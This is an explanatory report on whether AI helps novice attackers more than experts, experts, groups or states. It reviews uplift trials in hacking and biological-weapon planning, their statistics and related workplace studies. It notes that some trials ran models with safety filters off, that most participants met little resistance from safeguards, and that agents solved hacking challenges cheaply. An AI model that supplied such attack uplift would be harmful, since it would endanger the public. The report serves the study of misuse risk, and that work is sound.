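# Does AI help unskilled attackers more than experts, defenders and states?

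## What is the skill gradient, and how would we know if AI were flattening it?

The skill gradient is how steeply an attacker's chance of carrying out a harmful task rises with their own skill. It is steep for some of the worst harms, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a well-run network. These take training that few people have, so most people who want to do them cannot. AI systems that give anyone expert advice, or do expert work for them, could flatten the gradient by enabling unskilled people to do serious harm. They could also steepen it if skilled attackers get more out of the tools than unskilled ones.

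Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that unskilled and disturbed individuals might gain most from AI that makes mass killing easier. In *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI lowers barriers for malicious actors but also gives defenders powerful tools. They did not estimate which effect is larger.

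### Terms and actors

Uplift is how much better a person performs a task with AI than with other available tools, such as the internet. Organizations use the term differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance as uplift, the UK's AI safety institute looks at how bad actors might use AI to do harm, and OpenAI has used the word for changes between one version of a model and the next.

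AI has a skill-levelling effect when it narrows the gap between novices and experts, and an expert-favouring effect when it widens the gap by helping experts more. There is evidence of both in hacking. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave hacking challenges to 157 people for the UK's AI Security Institute. On the easiest challenge, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among more technical participants. That looks like levelling, though most of the trial's estimates were not statistically significant. In contrast, research on cybercrime summarised by the University of Edinburgh found that AI tools helped people who were already skilled, because using the tools well took skill.

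A second distinction is between assistance, where the AI advises and the person acts, and delegation, where the person sets the goal and an AI agent (a system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code) does the work. Aguirre's participants had chatbots from 2025, and almost none of them finished the harder challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to AI agents. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in all, on instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge. The researchers typed those instructions themselves, so the study tested the agents and not novices. Still, delegation changes which skill matters, because the person needs to be able to install and steer an agent but may need to know very little about hacking. ITPro reported that Anthropic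 has described the same shift among real attackers, with AI performing steps "on behalf of less sophisticated actors".

Attackers fall roughly onto a ladder:

- A novice has little or no training in the field.
- A technically able amateur has general technical ability or some background in the field, but no professional training in it.
- An expert has professional or doctoral-level training.
- An organised group, such as a ransomware gang, pools several people's skills with money and time.
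- A state adds intelligence services, laboratories and far larger budgets.

Well-resourced defenders, such as large software companies, banks and government security agencies, are separate from the ladder and can use the same AI. A capable actor is a person or group on any rung who can carry out a given attack, whether or not they want to.

Only the first three rungs differ mainly in skill. Groups and states also have more people and money, and researchers cannot enrol states in experiments, so evidence about the top of the ladder comes from intelligence assessments and records of real attacks. Even the bottom rung is defined differently from study to study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues admitted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques they tested. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework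 for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues tested people's ability to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and set a minimum as well as a maximum level of training. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The team left out complete beginners because they assumed beginners could not act on a model's guidance. That assumption is reasonable when the model only assists, but much weaker when people can delegate the work to it. Because definitions vary, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, calls for evaluators to state what they meant by "novice".

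### How an uplift trial works

The best tool for measuring uplift is the randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to have or not have AI. In one such trial, Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices and gave them all four hours of training in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to have leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked on their devices and on the network. Everyone worked alone for eight weeks on the same tasks in a wet lab, where people handle physical biological samples. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from scored the results.

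Chance assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, such as patience. If their results then differ by more than luck would produce, the AI caused the difference. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports a less reliable kind of comparison, from a hacking competition run by the training company Hack The Box. The company compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams and found gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The AI itself may have favoured experts, but teams that bring an AI agent to a competition may also differ from other teams in talent or money, and the comparison cannot separate those differences from the agent's effect.

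Studies usually compare people using AI with people who have only internet access, because attackers already have the internet. If the comparison group had no resources, information found in a public textbook would count as a benefit of AI. This comparison is getting harder to make because search engines now have AI built in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that some evaluators limit the comparison group to the online resources available in 2023. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies and found that the comparison varies widely, with some studies providing human experts or other software. One interviewee warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model is compared with whatever people used the year before, so every measured gain can be small even as the total gain becomes large.

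Trials also use students and professionals in place of real terrorists, and these participants have different motives and usually less time. Their skill with AI affects the results too. Luca Righetti, who worked on the laboratory trial and wrote about it for the evaluation organisation METR, points out that such a trial measures a combination of what the model can do and what people can get out of it. Safeguards differ between trials as well. Hong and colleagues used models with the safety filters switched off, while half of Aguirre's participants with AI ran into refusals. Having the filters off is closer to the position of someone with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify.

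The last design choice is what to score. Gupta and colleagues had specialists rate written plans. A plan can look good and still fail in the lab if the person carrying it out lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how gained by practice that is hard to write down. Hong's team scored physical samples, which is slower and more expensive but tests for tacit knowledge.

### What a statistically insignificant result shows

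In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet. The difference was statistically insignificant, meaning that luck alone could easily have produced it, but this doesn't prove that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. That rate was 6.6%, so the true rate with AI could plausibly have been anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

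The trial was limited by how few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they observed, they estimated a roughly 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the trial would have missed a real doubling nearly two times in three. The data still fit a doubling from a very low base, but not the jump of twenty percentage points the team had planned for.

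Detecting rare successes takes large trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, suggests at least 100 people with AI as a starting point for detecting successes that happen about 1% of the time. With 100 people, though, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the size of an effect with its interval, rather than just calling it "significant" or "not significant", and tying each claim to the people, AI system, comparison and period studied. It also sets a p-value threshold of 0.005 for new claims, where most fields accept 0.05. The stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but with a fixed number of participants it also misses more real effects, which is a problem when the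 effect is a hazard. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm does not rule it out on others.

Measuring the skill gradient is harder than measuring uplift. A trial of novices alone, like those run by Hong's team and Gupta's team, cannot show that the gap between novices and experts has narrowed, because experts may have gained just as much. Comparing gains requires participants at two or more skill levels. It also requires a larger sample, because the difference between two gains is noisier than either gain. With participants split evenly between novices and experts, detecting a difference between their gains takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall gain of the same size. The tasks also have to suit both groups. If experts succeed 95% of the time without AI, they have almost no room to improve, and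 AI will appear to narrow the gap however much it helps experts on harder work.

### A worked example

Suppose that a trial did have enough people at both levels, and produced these invented results.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain as a ratio | Gain as a difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 2% | 10% | 5 times | 8 points |
| Experts | 40% | 70% | 1.75 times | 30 points |

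Novices gained far more in relative uplift, which measures the gain as a ratio, but experts gained far more in absolute uplift, which measures it as a difference. Whether the gap narrowed also depends on the measure. Experts started out 20 times as likely to succeed as novices and ended up 7 times as likely, which suggests levelling, but their lead grew from 38 percentage points to 60, which suggests that AI favoured experts. The ratio also favours experts if the trial counts failures instead of successes, because experts' failure rate halved, from 60% to 30%, while novices' fell only from 98% to 90%.

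Published results invite the same confusion. *Novice Uplift?*, a blog post about a study of computer-based biology tasks, observes that the study's headline gain of 4.16 times came from novices whose accuracy rose from about 5% to about 17%. They improved a lot and were still wrong most of the time. (Dividing 17 by 5 gives 3.4. The published multiple presumably comes from the study's statistical model.)

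Unlike the other two measures, a threshold measure can show who can now do serious harm. It sets the level of performance an attack needs and identifies who reaches it. Gupta and colleagues called a gain material only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale. They separately checked whether the rated chance of success passed a level drawn from records of past plots. On a scale of 0 to 100, the novices' eight-point gain in the example would be too small to count as material, even though it was a fivefold gain.

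The threshold depends on the attack. If an attacker can easily try again, a 10% success rate may be enough. Over twenty independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 33% at the old novice rate to 88% at the new one. Other attacks require every step in a sequence to succeed. For an attack with five steps, each with the success rates in the table, AI raises the expert's chance of finishing from about 1% to about 17%. The novice's chance rises more than 3,000-fold, but only to 1 in 100,000, which is still too low to pose a threat.

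A group's success rate can also hide differences between people, because it is an average. A rate of ten per cent might mean that every novice has one chance in ten of succeeding, or that one novice in ten has become reliably competent and the other nine have learned nothing. Only in the second case has anyone passed a high threshold of competence.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether AI helps unskilled attackers most may want to know who gains most, who ends up most capable, or whose gain adds most danger. The first two questions can have different answers. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, sorted attackers into three tiers and estimated what AI would do for each by 2025. It expected the least skilled tier to gain most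 in deceiving people by email and similar means, though "from low base", but judged highly capable states the best placed to use AI in advanced operations. The order of gains also changed with the stage of the attack. The agency expected minimal gains for the upper two tiers in moving around inside a network after breaking in, and none for the lowest. An NCSC update in May 2025 still expected novices to rise from a low base and only highly capable states to be able to exploit AI fully in the near term. Both documents are forecasts and predate the agents that Sperisen and colleagues tested.

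The danger added by a gain from AI depends on how many people are at each skill level, what they want, and how much harm one success does, none of which any uplift trial measures. Gupta and colleagues left skilled people out of their study because most AI companies' safety rules are based on whether a model newly enables people who posed no credible threat before. That makes sense if the main fear is a lone attacker who lacks only the knowledge. Righetti argues that trials of AI helping teams of experts are essential too, although it is harder to recruit experts and to define success at research nobody has done before. Raising an expert team's chance of success from 40% to 70% might add more danger than raising many novices' chances to 10%, or less if the experts don't want to attack anyone. Defenders' gains also matter. The hacking challenges that Sperisen and colleagues used had no active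 defender, so an AI would have scored the same whether or not it also helped the people guarding the network.

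## Why might AI help beginners most, and why might it help experts most?

The simplest reason to expect AI to help beginners most is that they already know less of what it tells them. An expert who asks a chatbot about their own field will often get an answer they could have given themselves. But experts are better at acting on the answer, so AI might help them most instead. Researchers have tested both ideas on ordinary workers, who are much easier to study than attackers.

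### What AI gives beginners

Early experiments mostly found that AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 453 college-educated professionals and gave a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, average time fell by 40%, quality rose by 18%, and the gap between stronger and weaker workers narrowed.

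AI can also pass the best workers' habits on to everyone else. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 customer support workers as a large software company introduced an assistant that suggested replies during live chats. The rollout was staged rather than randomised, so the evidence is a little weaker than a randomised trial's. Workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced resolved about 30% more, while the best got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant.

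The assistant had learned from the conversations of successful workers, and less skilled workers who used it began to write more like skilled ones. They kept some of that skill, since they still worked faster than before when the assistant was down. These results are old and come from systems much weaker than today's, but the mechanism still applies.

The best workers rely partly on tacit knowledge, which they struggle to explain. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether AI could explain it for them, using maths tutoring for young children. They gave 320 tutoring conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each ended in a pupil's mistake and came with one reply from a novice tutor and another from an expert. They asked the model to extract the experts' thinking as a list of steps. Then they recruited people who had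 never tutored maths, split them into groups of 85 to 99, gave each group different guidance, and had each person reply to five new mistakes.

On a ten-point scale, novices with no guidance scored 0.84 points below experts. Guidance based on interviews with expert tutors reduced the gap to 0.43, and guidance that GPT-4o drew from the conversations reduced it to about zero. When GPT-4o wrote guidance without seeing any conversations, the gap was 0.48, so the examples of experts at work closed the rest of the gap.

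The result is striking, but the task was narrow. The AI's guidance beat the experts' own on how caring the replies were, but not significantly on how useful they were. GPT-4o also scored the replies, and its guidance told novices to praise the pupil's effort and finish with encouragement, which is easy to do and easy for a scorer to reward. The 95% interval for the final gap ran from 0.78 points in the novices' favour to 0.61 in the experts', so it doesn't establish that the two groups were equal. A text chat also records everything a tutor did. Skilled attackers have good reasons not to keep such records, and a transcript of physical work leaves out what the person did with their hands.

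AI also helps beginners get started. Someone who doesn't know which words to search for can describe a goal in plain language and get a plan back. Carrying out the plan is harder, as *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment at a large UK firm. Three groups of employees planned a web article and then wrote it, with or without the firm's AI tools. According to Fortune (2026), the groups were web analysts who regularly wrote such articles, marketing specialists who usually didn't, and software developers and data scientists whose work was unrelated. AI closed more of the gap with the web analysts for the marketing specialists than for the developers and data scientists, and more of it in planning than in writing. The experiment had only 78 employees, according to Outsource Accelerator's *AI helps employees learn faster but hits an 'expertise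 wall'*.

Delegation could help beginners even more, because they no longer have to learn the skill or follow instructions.

### What experts bring to the same tools

The clearest contrary result comes from an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly gave some owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide, then tracked revenue and profits for two months. The adviser had no clear effect on average. It lowered performance by nearly 10% among owners whose businesses had been doing badly and raised it by about 15% among those whose businesses had been doing well. The gain was uncertain (p = 0.07), but the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

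*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that stronger and weaker business owners got different results from an AI adviser because they chose to act on different pieces of advice. Neither the questions they asked nor the advice they received explained the difference. In an early draft, the difference was attributed to the harder problems that weaker owners brought to the adviser.

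Judgement also matters when the AI is wrong. In an experiment with management consultants, summarised in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), those using GPT-4 were 19% less likely to solve a task beyond the model's abilities. On tasks it could do, AI narrowed the gap between consultants. *Verified, not generated* (2026) concludes from studies like these that AI generally levelled performance where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good. It widened gaps or did harm where users had to decide what to accept.

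On that account, AI could help the same person a lot with one step of an attack and mislead them on the next. It also means that more reliable models should favour beginners, since they make fewer mistakes for an expert to catch.

Experts also have advantages that depend little on the quality of the AI's answers. An expert knows which step usually fails and can use the AI to work on it, while a beginner may spend weeks perfecting a step that was never the problem. Experts may also have equipment, colleagues and suppliers. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows why these could become more valuable as AI improves. In its model, the qualities of all the tasks in a job are multiplied together, so automating some tasks raises the value of doing the rest well. Someone with a working laboratory therefore gains more from an excellent design than someone who has nowhere to build it.

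Experts don't always gain, though. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that the AI disrupted the work of top performers. The AI also improved how workers dealt with customers, but not how well they resolved the underlying problems.

### A five-step attack

An example with invented numbers shows how much the mechanism matters. The attack chain in this example has five steps, all of which must succeed. A novice has a 0.3 chance of completing each step, and an expert has a 0.9 chance. If the steps are independent and one failure ends the attempt, the novice succeeds 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵) and the expert 59% (0.9⁵). The table adds three versions of AI to this example.

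| What AI does | Novice succeeds | Expert succeeds | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2% | 59% | 59 points |
| Guarantees at least 0.8 on every step | 33% | 59% | 26 points |
| Guarantees at least 0.8 on four steps, but not on one hands-on step | 12% | 59% | 47 points |
| Halves everyone's failure rate on every step | 12% | 77% | 66 points |

The simplest case for AI helping beginners most is that it guarantees a minimum level of performance on every step. This assumes that the AI can reliably do or direct each step, that novices follow it faithfully, and that experts ignore it because they are already better. Customer support fits this pattern, with large gains for the least skilled workers and almost none for the most skilled. So do tasks done entirely on a computer with no active opponent, such as the hacking challenges that agents solved in Sperisen and colleagues' work.

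If AI helps with every step except one hands-on step, the novice's chance of success is 12% instead of 33%. Even perfect help on the other four steps could raise it only to 30%. Laboratory work resembles this case because some of the tacit knowledge it requires is manual skill. So does any plot with a step that depends on access, such as getting a restricted material or a job inside the target organisation.

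Software development is an example of a chain with a weak link. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) matched developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people. Developers with the full set of tools, including autonomous agents, saved 180% more batches of code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and finished 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code. The study didn't randomly assign the tools, but the pattern is what we would expect from a chain with a weak link.

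The arithmetic also shows how progress can look slow and then sudden. Suppose AI raises the novice's chance of success to 0.8 on one step at a time. The overall chance goes from 0.2% to 0.6%, 1.7%, 5%, 12% and then 33%. Each improvement multiplies the chance by the same amount, but the first adds less than half a percentage point and the last adds 20. A trial run after AI had improved two steps could correctly find almost no absolute uplift, but its result would be a poor guide to the effect of improving the other three.

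The 12% may also be too low. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, people can spend the time AI saves them on the remaining tasks. A novice who leaves four steps to AI can practise the fifth, and if practice raises the chance of success at that step from 30% to 50%, the overall chance rises to 20%.

An AI that halves everyone's failure rate acts like an adviser who catches half of anyone's mistakes, perhaps by checking a plan or finding the fault in a program that won't run. The novice's chance of success rises nearly 50-fold, but that is a gain of only 11 points, compared with 18 for the expert, so the expert's lead grows. Assuming that AI halves novices' failure rate is probably generous, given what happened in Kenya. If they can't tell good advice from bad, and AI removes only a tenth of their failures, they succeed 0.7% of the time.

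Novices reach about 12% whether AI leaves out a hands-on step or halves failures, so a trial of only novices could not show which had happened.

The direction of the effect can also change as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models workers who either do a task themselves or delegate it, and finds that inequality in output often falls as the technology gets better and then rises again. The same can happen in the five-step chain. Suppose AI can do four of the steps and the person must do the fifth. As the AI improves from useless to a 90% success rate on each step, only the novice benefits, and the expert's lead falls from 59 points to 39. Beyond 90%, the expert delegates too. When the AI does the four steps perfectly, the novice succeeds 30% of the time and the expert 90%, a lead of 60 points, because the outcome now depends only on the step they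 do themselves.

### When agents do the work

Economic theory gives a reason to expect AI agents to favour experts more than chatbots did. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models an economy in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass difficult problems up to more knowledgeable ones. In this model, AI that can only advise helps the least knowledgeable most, because it solves their hard problems without competing for their routine work. AI that can work alone mainly helps the most knowledgeable, who can use it in place of junior staff. If it is as capable as the human problem-solvers, the least knowledgeable gain too.

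However, the model is about earnings. In it, basic autonomous AI hurts the least knowledgeable workers partly by taking over routine work and drawing away the experts who used to help them. A lone attacker has no routine job to lose and probably had no expert to ask, so delegating to AI should be better for unskilled attackers than for unskilled employees.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of agents in use, covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used the company's coding agent, Claude Code. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An AI model read each transcript, rated the user's expertise in the task, and judged whether the session had succeeded. Novices' sessions succeeded with hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33%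 for users rated intermediate or above. When something went wrong, 15% of experts' sessions recovered to reach that standard, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

Expertise here meant understanding the problem, not being able to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success rate of 34%, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Most of the benefit of expertise also came from reaching competence, with little more from mastery.

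These figures show who succeeds with an agent, but not who gains most from it, because Anthropic had no comparison group working without one. An accountant who could never have written a program alone may gain more from an agent than an engineer who only saves some time, even if the engineer succeeds more often. The model also inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well for other reasons may have made its user look more skilled.

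Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, avoided that problem by testing people's skills separately. They had 100 students build small applications by instructing an agent, without ever seeing the code. Success correlated at 0.39 with scores on a computer science test and at 0.29 with writing skill. Knowledge of computing therefore helped even people who did no programming, including after the researchers accounted for general reasoning ability. But a correlation of 0.39 explains only about 15% of the variation in students' success, so people with poor test scores could still do well.

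Experienced programmers also seem to use agents differently. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a study of the coding tool Cursor in which an extra 6.6 years of experience was associated with a 6% higher rate of accepting the agent's code. With older autocomplete tools, less experienced workers had accepted more. A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean better results. LeadDev reports that the experienced users also more often asked the agent to plan or explain before it wrote anything. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, found that they planned the work and supervised agents closely.

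Experts in a field can lack skill with AI agents. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a two-day industrial trial in which agents did not help developers finish more tasks, work faster or produce better-functioning solutions. It names the developers' inexperience with agents as a major factor. An expert attacker who is new to agents might therefore gain less at first than an amateur who uses them every day.

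Few studies directly compare what novices and experts gain from agents. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found that 78% of the relevant sources discussed novices and 53% discussed experts, but it could report no finding on how the two groups' results differed.

Delegation may also leave people less able to work alone. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) found in *(Im)Paired Programming* that coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of their own code and unprepared to extend it without the agent. By contrast, the support workers in Brynjolfsson's study, who read every suggestion and decided whether to send it, kept some of what they learned. A novice attacker who delegates may therefore be capable only while the agent is available. A company can cut off an attacker who is its customer, but nobody can take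 back an open-weight model that the attacker has downloaded.

### How far this carries over to attackers

Workers in these studies had help that attackers often lack. The support company gave its workers an assistant built for the job, and they could tell from customers' responses within minutes whether a reply had worked. Programmers can run a test to see whether their code works. Such feedback can matter as much as AI does. In the five-step chain, if a novice without AI can see when a step has failed and try it up to five times, their chance on each step rises from 0.3 to 0.83, and their chance of completing the attack rises from 0.2% to 40%. If they find out only at the end and have to start again from the beginning each time, their chance of completing it within five attempts is 1.2%.

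Some attackers get much more feedback than others. A scammer knows within hours whether a message drew a reply and can send thousands more. Someone learning to hack can practise lawfully on training platforms, though a real target may notice a failed attempt and respond. A person trying to make a biological weapon may not know whether an attempt failed, and can't ask a supervisor what went wrong. The results from customer support and programming should therefore apply best to fraud, less well to hacking and least well to biological weapons. AI could supply some of the missing feedback by helping to diagnose failures, but it has to rely on the novice's description of what happened, and a novice may not know which details matter.

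An employee who gets poor results from AI can take a course or watch a colleague, but an attacker who asks for help risks exposure. This should favour attackers who were trained before they had any harmful intent. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university-level biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. They expect lone actors to still be limited by their expertise and by the physical work. They expect organised groups to put information to use more easily, because they can pool skills and equipment.

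That is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits Anthropic's finding that the biggest difference was between novices and people with a working grasp of the subject. People with a working grasp far outnumber experts. If AI mainly helps them, the number of capable actors could grow considerably even if complete beginners still fail.

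## In biology on paper, do beginners or experts gain more from AI?

Many trials of AI and biological weapons take place entirely on paper. Participants answer technical questions or write plans, and specialists mark the results. These trials are cheaper and safer than laboratory work, but they test only what people know and how well they plan. Beginners have gained a great deal from AI on questions with a right answer, probably more than experts would. Their gains on whole plans have been small or uncertain, and people who already had relevant training have written the most workable plans.

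### The first trials

Two trials published in 2024 found no statistically significant benefit. In one, RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others, chosen at random, with an AI model as well. The two sets of plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to Gupta and colleagues' summary of the trial. The models dated from the summer of 2023. With only 15 teams, even if they were split equally, the trial was likely to detect a benefit only if AI improved plans by about one and a half standard deviations. An improvement that large would lift an average team above nine in ten of the teams without AI.

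OpenAI's trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), was unusual because it tested people at two levels of skill, with 50 experts and 50 students. The gains from AI were insignificant overall but larger for experts. This fits the view that AI favours experts, but the trial was too small to establish it. If half of each group had AI, each of the four resulting groups had only 25 people. The trial was then likely to detect a difference only if experts gained over a standard deviation more than students.

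### Beginners answering hard questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect with models from 2025. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having AI and only the internet. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Most of them did one long coding or design task, with or without AI. People with AI could use several leading models and compare the answers, and they had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

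The study's headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so it is larger than the ratio between the two success rates of about 5% and 17%.

A score of 17% is poor, but the marking was strict. In three of the eight tests, each question listed several statements, and people scored only if they picked out every true one. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. If each question had six statements and people judged each one independently, novices without AI would have judged 61% of statements correctly, which is not much better than guessing. With AI they would have judged 81% correctly, about the same as the experts' 78%. Strict marking may still be the right way to judge danger, because one wrong step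 can ruin a real procedure.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test about human pathogens, novices with AI scored 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts and 10.4% for novices without AI. Experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% compared with 25.3% for novices with AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues, so the study does not show how well experts would score with AI.

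The novices would often have done better by copying the AI's answers. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% on its own, almost twice the score of novices who had AI. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical research, it scored 60.5% and the novices scored 42.2%. Most of the novices tried to check what the models told them, but they presumably knew too little biology to tell when a model was right. The novices clearly beat the models on one test, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. But a few participants had found those questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

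AI can level scores on tests like these because anyone can copy its answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model scored 58% by itself on a version of the virology test. A novice and an expert who both handed in its answers would each get 58%. Compared with the scores without AI in Zhang's study, the novice would gain 53 points and the expert 36. Experts could gain more by correcting the model's mistakes, but to match the novice's gain they would have to correct about two-fifths of those mistakes.

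Novices with AI did no better than those without it on one task, a long exercise in virology design. They scored 53.4%, against 58.2% for those without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the benefit of using AI to find the right source. If so, some of the uplift on other tasks may also have come from better searching, and a novice who already had a good reading list would gain less. This result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models refused some requests.

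The study has two other limits. The results on the written tests rest on ten people, and some participants, though beginners in biology, already had experience evaluating or prompting AI models. Safeguards did little to hold participants back, since about 90% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

### Beginners planning an attack

An attacker needs a plan in which every part works, and AI has helped beginners less with producing one. Gupta and colleagues tested an unreleased Amazon model with 527 people, most of whom had a little relevant science education. Each person played an assigned type of attacker with a set target, weapon and budget ($7,500 in the biological scenario). In biology, 49 people planned with the model from the start and 45 planned without it. Another 45 planned without it on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Each plan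 received four to six scores from specialists who did not know which plans had involved AI.

For the researchers to call an improvement material, it had to appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised plans, as well as being statistically significant and large enough. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The specialists' average ratings gave biological plans made with AI a 7% chance of delivering the weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. The figures for radiological plans were 23% and 21%. (Technical and operational specialists rated the plans separately, and these are the lower of the two averages.)

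Amazon then trained the model to resist the uses that had raised concern and updated its content filters. When the company repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that a developer can remove this kind of uplift from a model it controls. But people could still get it from an open-weight model of similar ability if the developer added no such safeguards or users removed them.

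The study found no material gain in biology, but it could have missed a smaller one. With 49 people planning from scratch with the model and 90 without it, the study was likely to detect an improvement of about half a standard deviation, but correcting for testing many measures at once made it less sensitive. Requiring improvement on both new and revised plans could also hide a real gain. In at least one of the four fields, the model had significant effects on both, but in opposite directions.

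Another flaw in the design favoured the model. Nobody spent a second day revising a plan without it, so some of the improvement in revised plans may have come from the extra day's work. Even with this bias, the study found no material uplift in biology.

These results probably differ from Zhang's largely because the tasks differed. People answering a test question know what they need to find out, but people writing a plan have to work out which questions matter, and a good answer to one does not fix a mistake elsewhere. In chemistry, specialists judged that 69% of the AI-assisted work contained expert-level instruction, but the technical quality of the plans did not materially improve. Either the internet already provided enough for a plan of that quality, or people with little training could not turn expert advice into a better plan. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.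 The participants also differed, and Zhang's could compare several models while Gupta's had one.

### Biologists with doctorates

Anthropic has tested people with much more training. In April 2026, it reported a trial of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had held back from general release, with biologists who had PhD-level training. They had no background in weapons or biodefence, so they were still beginners in the specialised work that a weapon would need. The company gave them up to 16 hours to write a complete laboratory procedure for producing a difficult virus. Graders checked each procedure at 18 points where an error would guarantee failure.

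The 12 biologists who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these fatal errors, and the ten who used an older model, Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Six others who had only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos group. In an earlier trial, ten biologists using the still older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, oddly fewer than the Opus 4.6 group did. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days rather than three, but the reversal also shows how much luck can affect groups of ten.

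No participant wrote a procedure that would have worked. The best had two fatal errors, and all but two participants made at least four. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 fatal errors would be notable. If errors were independent and equally likely at each point, fewer than 1% of procedures would have no fatal errors at an average of 4.3, and about 15% would have none at an average of 1.8.

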